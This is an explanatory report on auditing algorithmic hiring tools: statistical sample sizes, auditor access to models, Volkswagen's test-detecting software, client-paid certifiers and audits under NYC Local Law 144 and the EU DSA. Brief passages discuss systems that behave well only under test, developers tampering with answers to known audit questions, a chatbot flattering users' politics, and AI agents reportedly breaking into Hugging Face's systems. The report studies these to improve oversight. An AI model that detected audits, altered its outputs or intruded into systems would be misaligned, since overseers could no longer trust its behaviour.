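An inspector needs a larger sample when the groups are unequal in size, and Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) note in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* that auditors have had little guidance on this. Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 10% of applicants, and the tool selects 40% of them and 50% of everyone else. The inspector now needs 211 people from the minority and 1,899 others, or 2,110 in total instead of 770. Even with an unlimited number of people from the majority, she would need 189 from the minority. With only 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from the minority, she would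 have about an even chance of detecting the gap.

When a group is very small, even the most extreme result may be inconclusive, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains. Suppose the hiring tool, which rejects 55% of all applicants, rejects all five women over 60 from one minority. That would happen by chance slightly more than 5% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The inspector would have to pool records from several employers, which a court may not accept, or examine the five files individually.

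Checking many groups also causes false alarms. If an inspector makes ten separate comparisons at 95% confidence and the tool treats every group equally, she has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. A common correction is to divide the permitted 5% error rate by ten, but that raises the number of cases needed per group from 385 to 653.

Too small a sample can even mislead an auditor about which group a model treats more harshly. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts whether people released from prison will reoffend. The model was harsher on Black people by seven percentage points, yet it appeared harsher on white people in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. These error rates are higher than simple random sampling would produce, probably because the simulation also varied the data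 used to train the model. Still, a company that hands over 500 records may look cooperative while giving the auditor too little data for a reliable audit.

### How much access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only submit inputs and see outputs, while white-box access lets her examine and retrain the model itself. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

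"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that an auditor needs to do more than submit inputs and see the outputs. She can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so she may miss rare failures. She can't test the parts of a system separately, so a filter that corrects the final scores could hide a biased model underneath. If the developer knows her test questions, it can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the cause.

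Internal access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If nobody can tell from the model's internal values whether a user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An inspector could check the hiring model for traces of applicants' sex in the same way.

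In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum auditors need. They point out that it exposes fewer of the company's secrets, works for any kind of model, and lets auditors repeat a test as often as they like.

Experiments suggest that the right level of access depends on what the inspector wants to know. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models and estimated the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups. With enough computing power, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing more of the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs.

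They got the opposite result when they tried to detect whether a developer had replaced a model's real answers. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, however many queries she made, and internal access helped most. The models were far simpler than a commercial hiring tool, so the exact figures may not apply to one. But an inspector who wants to check the ratio of 0.72 should probably ask for more applicant records first, and one who suspects the company of altering answers should ask for internal access.

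Even a little extra access can reduce the number of cases an auditor needs. In one test in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), auditors who saw only decisions needed 191 cases on average, while those who saw the scores needed 94. A score gives an auditor more information than a decision because it also shows how close the case was to the cut-off, such as 59 when the cut-off is 60.

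Companies object that access would expose trade secrets and personal data. The risk is real. People have used even black-box access to copy models and extract training data, as Goyal and colleagues note. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable when an inspector is measuring selection rates, but much weaker when the company may have altered the outputs.

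Without legal powers, auditors have to accept the company's terms. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

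Full internal access is rarer still. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. Access is also a problem for hiring software built on another company's language model, because the software company may have only black-box access itself and so couldn't give an inspector more.

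There are several ways to give inspectors access while protecting secrets:

- **Secure rooms.** Inspectors work on computers with no outside network and no means of exporting data, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests for those who examine model weights. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already visit nuclear facilities in person.
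- **Controlled connections.** An inspector can run tests on the model remotely without being able to copy it. She could also develop her tests on a mock version and have the company run them on the real one.
- **Legal duties.** Villani's sworn auditors would take an oath, and financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues think such rules could make auditors no riskier than employees, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.
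- **Confidentiality rings.** A court can restrict sensitive evidence to a small group of people, an approach that the EU's Court of Justice has accepted in competition cases, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

An inspector can sometimes use group totals instead of individuals' personal data. Zaccour and colleagues found that adding random errors to these totals to protect individuals seldom misled auditors unless the sample was small or the errors were very large. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only group totals to examine the tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowance. Its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

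Under Article 74 of the AI Act, as the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces it, a market surveillance authority can demand a system's source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance, and only after other tests have been exhausted or proved insufficient. This order is sensible for most inspections, but if a system behaves well only during tests, the authority may see no reason to ask for the code.

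### The Volkswagen case

Some certified cars have been able to detect when they were being tested. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with emissions certificates from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the standard laboratory test, the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect the test, then switched on the full emission controls. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

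A small research project exposed the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. In 2014 the engineers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen gave regulators other explanations for more than a year, then admitted the truth in September 2015, after they refused to certify its 2016 diesel models.

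The certificates accurately recorded how the cars performed in the laboratory, but the regulators had assumed that the cars would perform similarly on the road. The engineers found the problem with a black-box test, without ever seeing the software. The test worked because they ran it under ordinary driving conditions.

Cen and Alur argue that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the system can't tell an audit from ordinary use. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that companies can also manipulate audits of algorithms.

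### Safeguards against a staged test

The West Virginia engineers' approach also works for software: compare behaviour under test with behaviour in ordinary use.

**Samples from live operation.** The inspector picks 300 decisions at random from the employer's recent records and reruns the applications on the certified version. If the live system had produced a different result in 1% of cases, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. She has to choose the sample herself, because the employer could pick decisions that match. She should also ask some of the applicants what they submitted and what answer they got, in case the employer has altered its records.

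**Unannounced checks.** Benoit Rottembourg, a researcher at the French institute Inria, says that a platform must not be able to tell easily that an auditor's queries are fictitious. For the hiring tool, the invented applications would have to vary in style and arrive over several weeks among real ones. But he also says a test should not disrupt the system. An employer that suddenly received 770 extra applications would notice and waste time on them. It would be better to measure selection rates from real records and use a few dozen invented applications to check that those records have not been falsified.

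The inspector also needs a record of what earlier versions of the software did. For each decision, the log should contain the application, the score, the cut-off, the software version and any change made by a recruiter. Logs are weak evidence if the company can edit them. To make later changes detectable, the company could send a copy of the logs to an outside body every day or publish cryptographic commitments to them.

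The inspector can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the certified model file and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the live server. If the two differ, the company is not running the model she tested. She also has to compare the rest of the system, including the cut-off, any filters and the order in which recruiters see candidates.

Identical model files can produce different results because of rounding. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports on fairness tests of the same models under different numerical settings. Of 17 verdicts so close to the pass mark that sampling error alone left them uncertain, 6 changed in at least one setting, while none of the 43 clearer verdicts did. The inspector should therefore record the numerical settings along with the model file. If a borderline pass becomes a fail, she should check those settings before accusing the company of cheating.

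## Whether certifiers paid by their clients can be trusted

An auditor with full access to a system may still have a reason to overlook problems she finds, because in most certification schemes the company she audits chooses her, pays her, and can hire someone else the next year.

Suppose two firms offer to audit the hiring tool for the same fee. One would let the software company leave out the 150 incomplete applications and report an impact ratio of 0.82. The other would insist on counting them and report 0.72. The company can hire the first firm and get the higher ratio without bribing anyone. If enough clients do the same, the second firm will have to relax its standards or close.

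Most algorithm auditors don't publish their results, so nobody knows how often this happens. The best evidence comes from fields where researchers can repeat the auditor's measurements.

### A randomised trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules looked strict in other respects. Audit teams needed qualifications in four technical fields and had to renew their licence every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

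In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Because the average fee was so far below this, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four features:

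1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

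Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors.

| | Plant chose the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

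Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while rechecks found that 59% did. Incompetence doesn't explain the difference, because the audit firms that worked under both systems in the second year (15 of the 34) reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

The plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution. J-PAL, the research network that the four economists belong to, puts the cut at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

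The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Rechecks do little if a plant can still look for a lenient auditor, random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work, and a plant can undermine a higher fee with side payments. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus's effect.

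Gujarat extended only part of the system to the whole state. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which supported the trial, found that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending outsiders to recheck the measurements. The statewide system may therefore work less well than the trial did. Two other Indian states studied the scheme and decided to keep letting plants certify themselves.

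### Emissions tests in New York

In New York State, drivers choose which licensed garage tests their car's emissions, and the state fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. At the time of the study, a test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in a station's pass rate, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Because 93% of cars pass anyway, this rise is equivalent to passing slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

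The study was observational, so stations in busy areas might differ in other ways, but the details suggest leniency. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or electricity company, didn't pass more cars when more stations were nearby. The effect was strong for cars built from 1996 to 2000, whose tests are easier to manipulate, and disappeared for newer ones. Stations in their first year, which needed to attract customers, responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones.

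Car inspection stations have a reason to be lenient because they can earn more from repairs than from inspections, and failing a car can lose them a customer. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, and maintaining an ordinary car can cost more than $2,000 a year. An audit firm has a similar reason to be lenient if it hopes to sell consulting or training to the software company it audits.

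The New York study also shows that fixing the price doesn't stop examiners from competing by being lenient if clients can choose their examiner. Government checks didn't remove the problem either, although in 2010 the state audited every station at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. Under the EU rules of the time, TÜV Rheinland had to assess the design file and the factory's quality system, but had no general duty to test the implants. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected PIP's business records.

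PIP's design file specified an approved gel, but the company filled many implants with cheaper industrial silicone. It gave the auditors complete paperwork for the approved gel and hid the rest, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). In March 2010 French government inspectors following up reports of ruptured implants found the industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland then suspended its certificates, and the French health ministry later advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. In 2013 a criminal court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud and treated TÜV Rheinland as one of his victims.

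TÜV Rheinland says that it could not have detected the fraud. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that French judges disagreed, because PIP had obviously bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. An auditor could have found this out without a laboratory. A factory that makes 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each needs 30 tonnes of gel, so if its invoices for approved gel add up to only 10 tonnes, something else is going into the implants.

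Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV Rheinland should have checked those documents. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or read business records. But they had a "duty to be alert", and if there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps needed to deal with it. The Court left national law to decide when a patient could claim compensation, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) warned that this might increase uncertainty.

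According to TÜV Rheinland, German courts rejected the claims in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed lawsuits. Germany's highest civil court accepted in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, but no claim there succeeded.

The French courts changed direction several times. The table draws on summaries from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) and the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). It also draws on news reports from Le Quotidien du Médecin, Medical Xpress (2018) and Medical Xpress's *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

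| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV Rheinland is liable |
| July 2015 | Aix appeal court | It is not liable, and hundreds of women must repay their damages |
| January 2017 | Toulon, in a second case | It is liable and must pay €60 million in advance for 20,000 women |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | The 2015 ruling was wrong, and a Paris court must hear the case again |
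| February 2021 | Aix, in the second case | It is liable to 13,456 women |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | It is liable, but only from September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Parts of the 2021 rulings are invalid, and a Lyon court must decide them again |

Both sides presented the 2023 decisions as a success. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stressed that the court had overturned some or all of each appeal ruling, while Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had confirmed the company's liability for good. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299* (2023) suggests that both could be partly right, because at least part of the remaining dispute was about when liability began. One appeal court had blamed the certifier for PIP's use of the CE mark from April 2001, but had also found that the fraud began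 in late 2002 and that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. In January 2024 the court again accepted that the certifier could be liable for not making unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

After the same eight visits, the certifier owed nothing in Germany but owed each successful claimant in France €3,000 under the 2021 Aix ruling. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* adds that a certifier can't always use the manufacturer's fraud as a defence, since a court may decide that a thorough inspection would have uncovered it.

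The Aix court also turned away 6,205 women because their documents didn't show that they had the certified model. A woman rejected by a certified hiring tool could face the same difficulty if the employer kept no record of which version scored her.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Only the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could certify the 737 MAX, so Boeing could not look for a milder regulator. But the FAA had long let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit with this authority, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

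The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. A committee of the House of Representatives later found that four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency.

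In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, although it still relied on a single sensor. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers didn't. By November of that year, the FAA had handed 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit. In an internal survey that month, 39% of the unit's members who answered reported signs of undue pressure.

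The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The Boeing employees had the technical knowledge and access that outside auditors often lack, but the company they were checking controlled their careers. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each member of such units and made it an offence for managers to interfere with their work. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, the maker of a hiring tool will have more freedom than Boeing had.

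### In defence of paid certifiers

PIP and the 737 MAX are famous because they were disasters, so they can't show how often paid certifiers get things wrong. Notified bodies have certified many thousands of devices that caused no scandal, and flying remained very safe during decades when the FAA delegated work to manufacturers.

But the lack of a scandal is also weak evidence when mistakes are hard to see. Discrimination by a hiring tool is at least as hard to see as the false reports by Gujarat's auditors. They were filing these on a large scale, and nobody could measure the problem until someone repeated their tests.

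Certifiers also have reputations to protect. Underwriters Laboratories has tested electrical goods in the US since 1894, and manufacturers pay for the tests. But insurers supported its early work, and they lost money when a badly tested product caused a fire. Reputation is a much weaker safeguard if the people who rely on a certificate never learn that it was wrong. In New York, drivers may have valued a garage's reputation for leniency.

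The best part of the defence is that the rules have improved. According to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017), the PIP case heavily influenced the revision of EU device law. The new regulation required notified bodies to visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years. It also normally limited lead auditors to three years with the same manufacturer. An unannounced visit would have made PIP's fraud much harder to hide. The three-year limit is less reassuring, because Gujarat had a similar limit for whole audit firms and 29% of readings were still falsely reported as compliant.

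Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. In October 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents TÜV Rheinland and its competitors, said that EU countries still differ considerably in how they supervise and enforce product rules, and called for an EU agency to deal with this.

### Who assigns, pays, rechecks and is liable

The evidence is strongest for taking the choice of auditor away from the client, as the Gujarat trial did. The New York study shows what can happen when clients keep that choice, even at a fixed price. The fee should cover the cost of the work and not depend on the result.

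An independent inspector should repeat a random sample of audits without warning. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and the inspector rechecks 20% of all reports at random, the inspector has an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of the ten. This only works if the auditor loses money or her licence when the results don't match.

Evidence on liability is weaker. The threat of damages should make certifiers more careful, but no experiment has tested this, and the PIP litigation was so slow and unpredictable that it probably gave them little guidance. The threat may have even less effect in hiring, where a rejected applicant can rarely prove that a better audit would have got her the job.

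The table compares the Gujarat trial with current rules. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, makes very large online platforms commission a yearly audit, and New York City requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring software.

| | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who rechecks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Independent colleges, 20% at random |
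| AI Act, notified bodies | Usually the provider | The provider | National authorities supervise the notified body, with no fixed share of rechecks |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | The European Commission can investigate, with no fixed share of rechecks |
| New York City | The employer or software company | The employer or software company | No routine rechecks |
| California's SB 813 | The company | The company, at a rate that can't depend on the result | No random rechecks |

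The AI Act also requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and bars it from selling the provider consultancy. The body must tell other notified bodies when it refuses or withdraws an approval, and the provider must declare that it hasn't made the same application elsewhere. These rules make it harder to try one assessor after another, but they don't stop a provider from first choosing one known to be lenient. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance, but the Act doesn't specify when a person harmed by a wrongly certified system can claim on it. Providers can choose their assessor except where a public authority does the assessment, as with police biometric systems.

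The Act does not require outside assessment of the hiring tool, so none of this applies to it. If the EU did require it for hiring tools, a regulator could copy the Gujarat system at moderate cost. It could collect a fixed fee from each software company, assign a qualified auditor at random, and send a second team to repeat one audit in five. If 100 companies each paid €7,500, the Commission's upper estimate for verification, 20 repeat audits at the same price would add €1,500 per company.

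If auditors were assigned at random, companies would object to sharing secrets with an auditor they hadn't chosen, and they might get one who knew little about their kind of model. A regulator could protect the secrets with confidentiality rules and limit the draw to auditors who know that kind of model. Voluntary certificates are harder to reform this way, because a company that dislikes the auditor it draws can do without a certificate.

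## What legally required audits have found in New York and under the Digital Services Act

New York City has required yearly audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of very large online platforms. Under both laws, the company chooses and pays its auditor but must publish the results, so outsiders can examine them.

### New York's Local Law 144

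The city's law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reads those words narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement or other factors (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

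An employer that uses such a tool has to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, though the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. She may leave out a racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the hiring tool's ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool without violating this law.

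An employer that skips these steps risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, job advertisement or applicant, so the maximum total fine is unknown.

For tools that give scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the overall median. A statistical critique, *Local Law 144* (2023), argues that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. With the bell curves used earlier for the hiring tool, about 55% of men and 41% of women would score above the median, a ratio of 0.74. If an employer interviewed only applicants above a score that 12% of men reach, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's would be 0.52, but the audit would still report 0.74.

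The rules also leave a lot to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that they don't specify how she should get access to the tool, what evidence she should collect, or whether she should audit the software alone or the whole hiring process around it.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits a few months after the law took effect. The students searched as if they were applying for jobs and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers had chosen the employers at random from a list of mainly companies that recruit Cornell graduates. They then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

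| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice an employer emailed. But the audits were supposed to be public, and even trained searchers found it hard to tell them apart from privacy notices and diversity reports.

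For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The city keeps no central register, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which removed the earlier figures.

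Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. The Cornell researchers knew of one employer that had taken down an audit showing two ratios below 0.8, although they couldn't establish why.

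Some of the favorable ratios may also be wrong. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing demographic data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. Suppose 200 of the 600 women who apply through the hiring tool don't state their sex, and the tool selects 40 of them. The auditor can count only the other 400 women, of whom the tool selects 176, or 44%. If the tool selects 50% of men, she would report a ratio of 0.88. But it selects only 36% of all 600 women, so the true ratio is 0.72.

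### Breaking the law or staying outside it

An employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether there should have been one. The Cornell researchers call this "null compliance". Because of it, they refused to conclude that most employers broke the law, even though that would be the simplest explanation for the missing audits.

Suppose a recruiter gives the hiring tool's score 40% of the weight, her own reading of the CV 40%, and a phone call 20%. The score doesn't outweigh every other criterion, so the employer needs no audit. If she raises the score to 45% and lowers the CV to 35%, the employer needs one. An applicant can't see these weights, and the employer may not have written them down. The weights also may not reflect how the recruiter actually decides. If she never opens the files below the cut-off, she rejects those applicants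 on the score alone.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. This suggests that many employers interpreted the law as not covering them, but only 26 of the 391 employers replied, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law had little reason to do so.

The auditors' accounts are better evidence of actual violations, because a client that accepts that its tool is covered has no right to keep the audit private. The client still has a motive to do so, because a lawsuit could cost it far more than the city's fine, and a published ratio of 0.72 would give a rejected woman much of what she needs for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. Legal advisers may reasonably conclude that publishing the audit is riskier than withholding it.

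Each explanation is probably true of some employers. Nobody can say how many fit each one without examining how recruiters use the scores, which requires legal powers that students and applicants don't have.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The city department does have such powers. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the department had used them from July 2023 to June 2025, and called its enforcement "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025.

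The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was even told to complain to the employer. (Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells these audits.)

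The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. These violations are unproven, but a few borderline cases can't explain such a large difference. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

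The department took the names of those 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so even a perfect review would have missed the main problem, which was employers that had not published one.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had to depend on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools, but declined to study why people complain so rarely or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

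That may change under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

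Connecticut has borrowed from New York's law but left out the audit. Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that employers there will have to tell applicants about automated hiring tools from October 2027. Employers won't have to test the tools for bias, although a court may consider any testing they have done.

### How audits work under the Digital Services Act

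The DSA avoids New York's problem of scope because the European Commission publicly designates each platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires a yearly audit of each designated service. By December 2025, 23 of the 25 services due to publish a report had done so. Anyone could see that the other two, the shopping platform Temu and a pornography site, had not.

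The audit covers far more than algorithms. For example, a platform must respond to reports of illegal content, keep a public archive of advertisements, and explain the main criteria it uses to recommend posts. It must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health.

The Commission's more detailed rules, announced in EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, cover auditors' skills and independence and the principles they must follow. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels used in financial auditing. They give a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion on each of the platform's duties, then an overall opinion.

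If an opinion isn't positive, the auditor has to recommend improvements. The platform has one month to prepare a response, which it must publish. It can reject a recommendation, but has to give its reasons and describe any alternative measures.

### Two rounds of results

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of reports, published in late 2024 and late 2025. KPMG itself audits some of the audited platforms, so it is partly describing its own work.

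About 16 of the 19 services received a negative overall opinion in the first round, and 19 of 23 did in the second. Failing one duty is normally enough for a negative overall opinion, so these figures make compliance look worse than it was. For individual duties, the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the rounds, and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. These percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

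The results are still striking after the evidence on auditors paid by their clients. In Gujarat, such auditors reported almost no violations of the dust limit, whereas the platforms' auditors criticised nearly every client. Part of the reason may be that many DSA duties are specific and easy to check. The second-round results for four duties show how much this matters:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
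|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

An auditor can take a sample of reports about illegal content and count how many of the people who sent them received an answer. If many received none, she would struggle to justify a positive conclusion. But no law or standard specifies how well a platform has to assess its effect on elections, so an auditor who wants to reach a "negative" conclusion there has to defend her own opinion against the client's.

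Albert (2025) found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that auditors mainly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks and linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, the Digital Services Act requires a platform to assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". At least three auditors recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this, which spared them from judging whether any particular feature had needed an assessment.

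The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that some audits used compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined. For example, if the law requires an answer "without undue delay" and a platform defines that as ten days, an auditor may find that the platform met its target in 98% of cases without asking whether ten days is too long.

The duties on recommendation algorithms come closest to algorithm inspection. A very large platform has to explain its main criteria for recommendations in plain language and offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In the first round of audits, 13% to 25% of opinions on these duties were negative, and in the second none were. Disclosure has improved, although auditors still commented that many platforms gave too little detail about how they weight the criteria. A positive opinion doesn't mean that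 the algorithm is safe or fair, because these duties don't require that.

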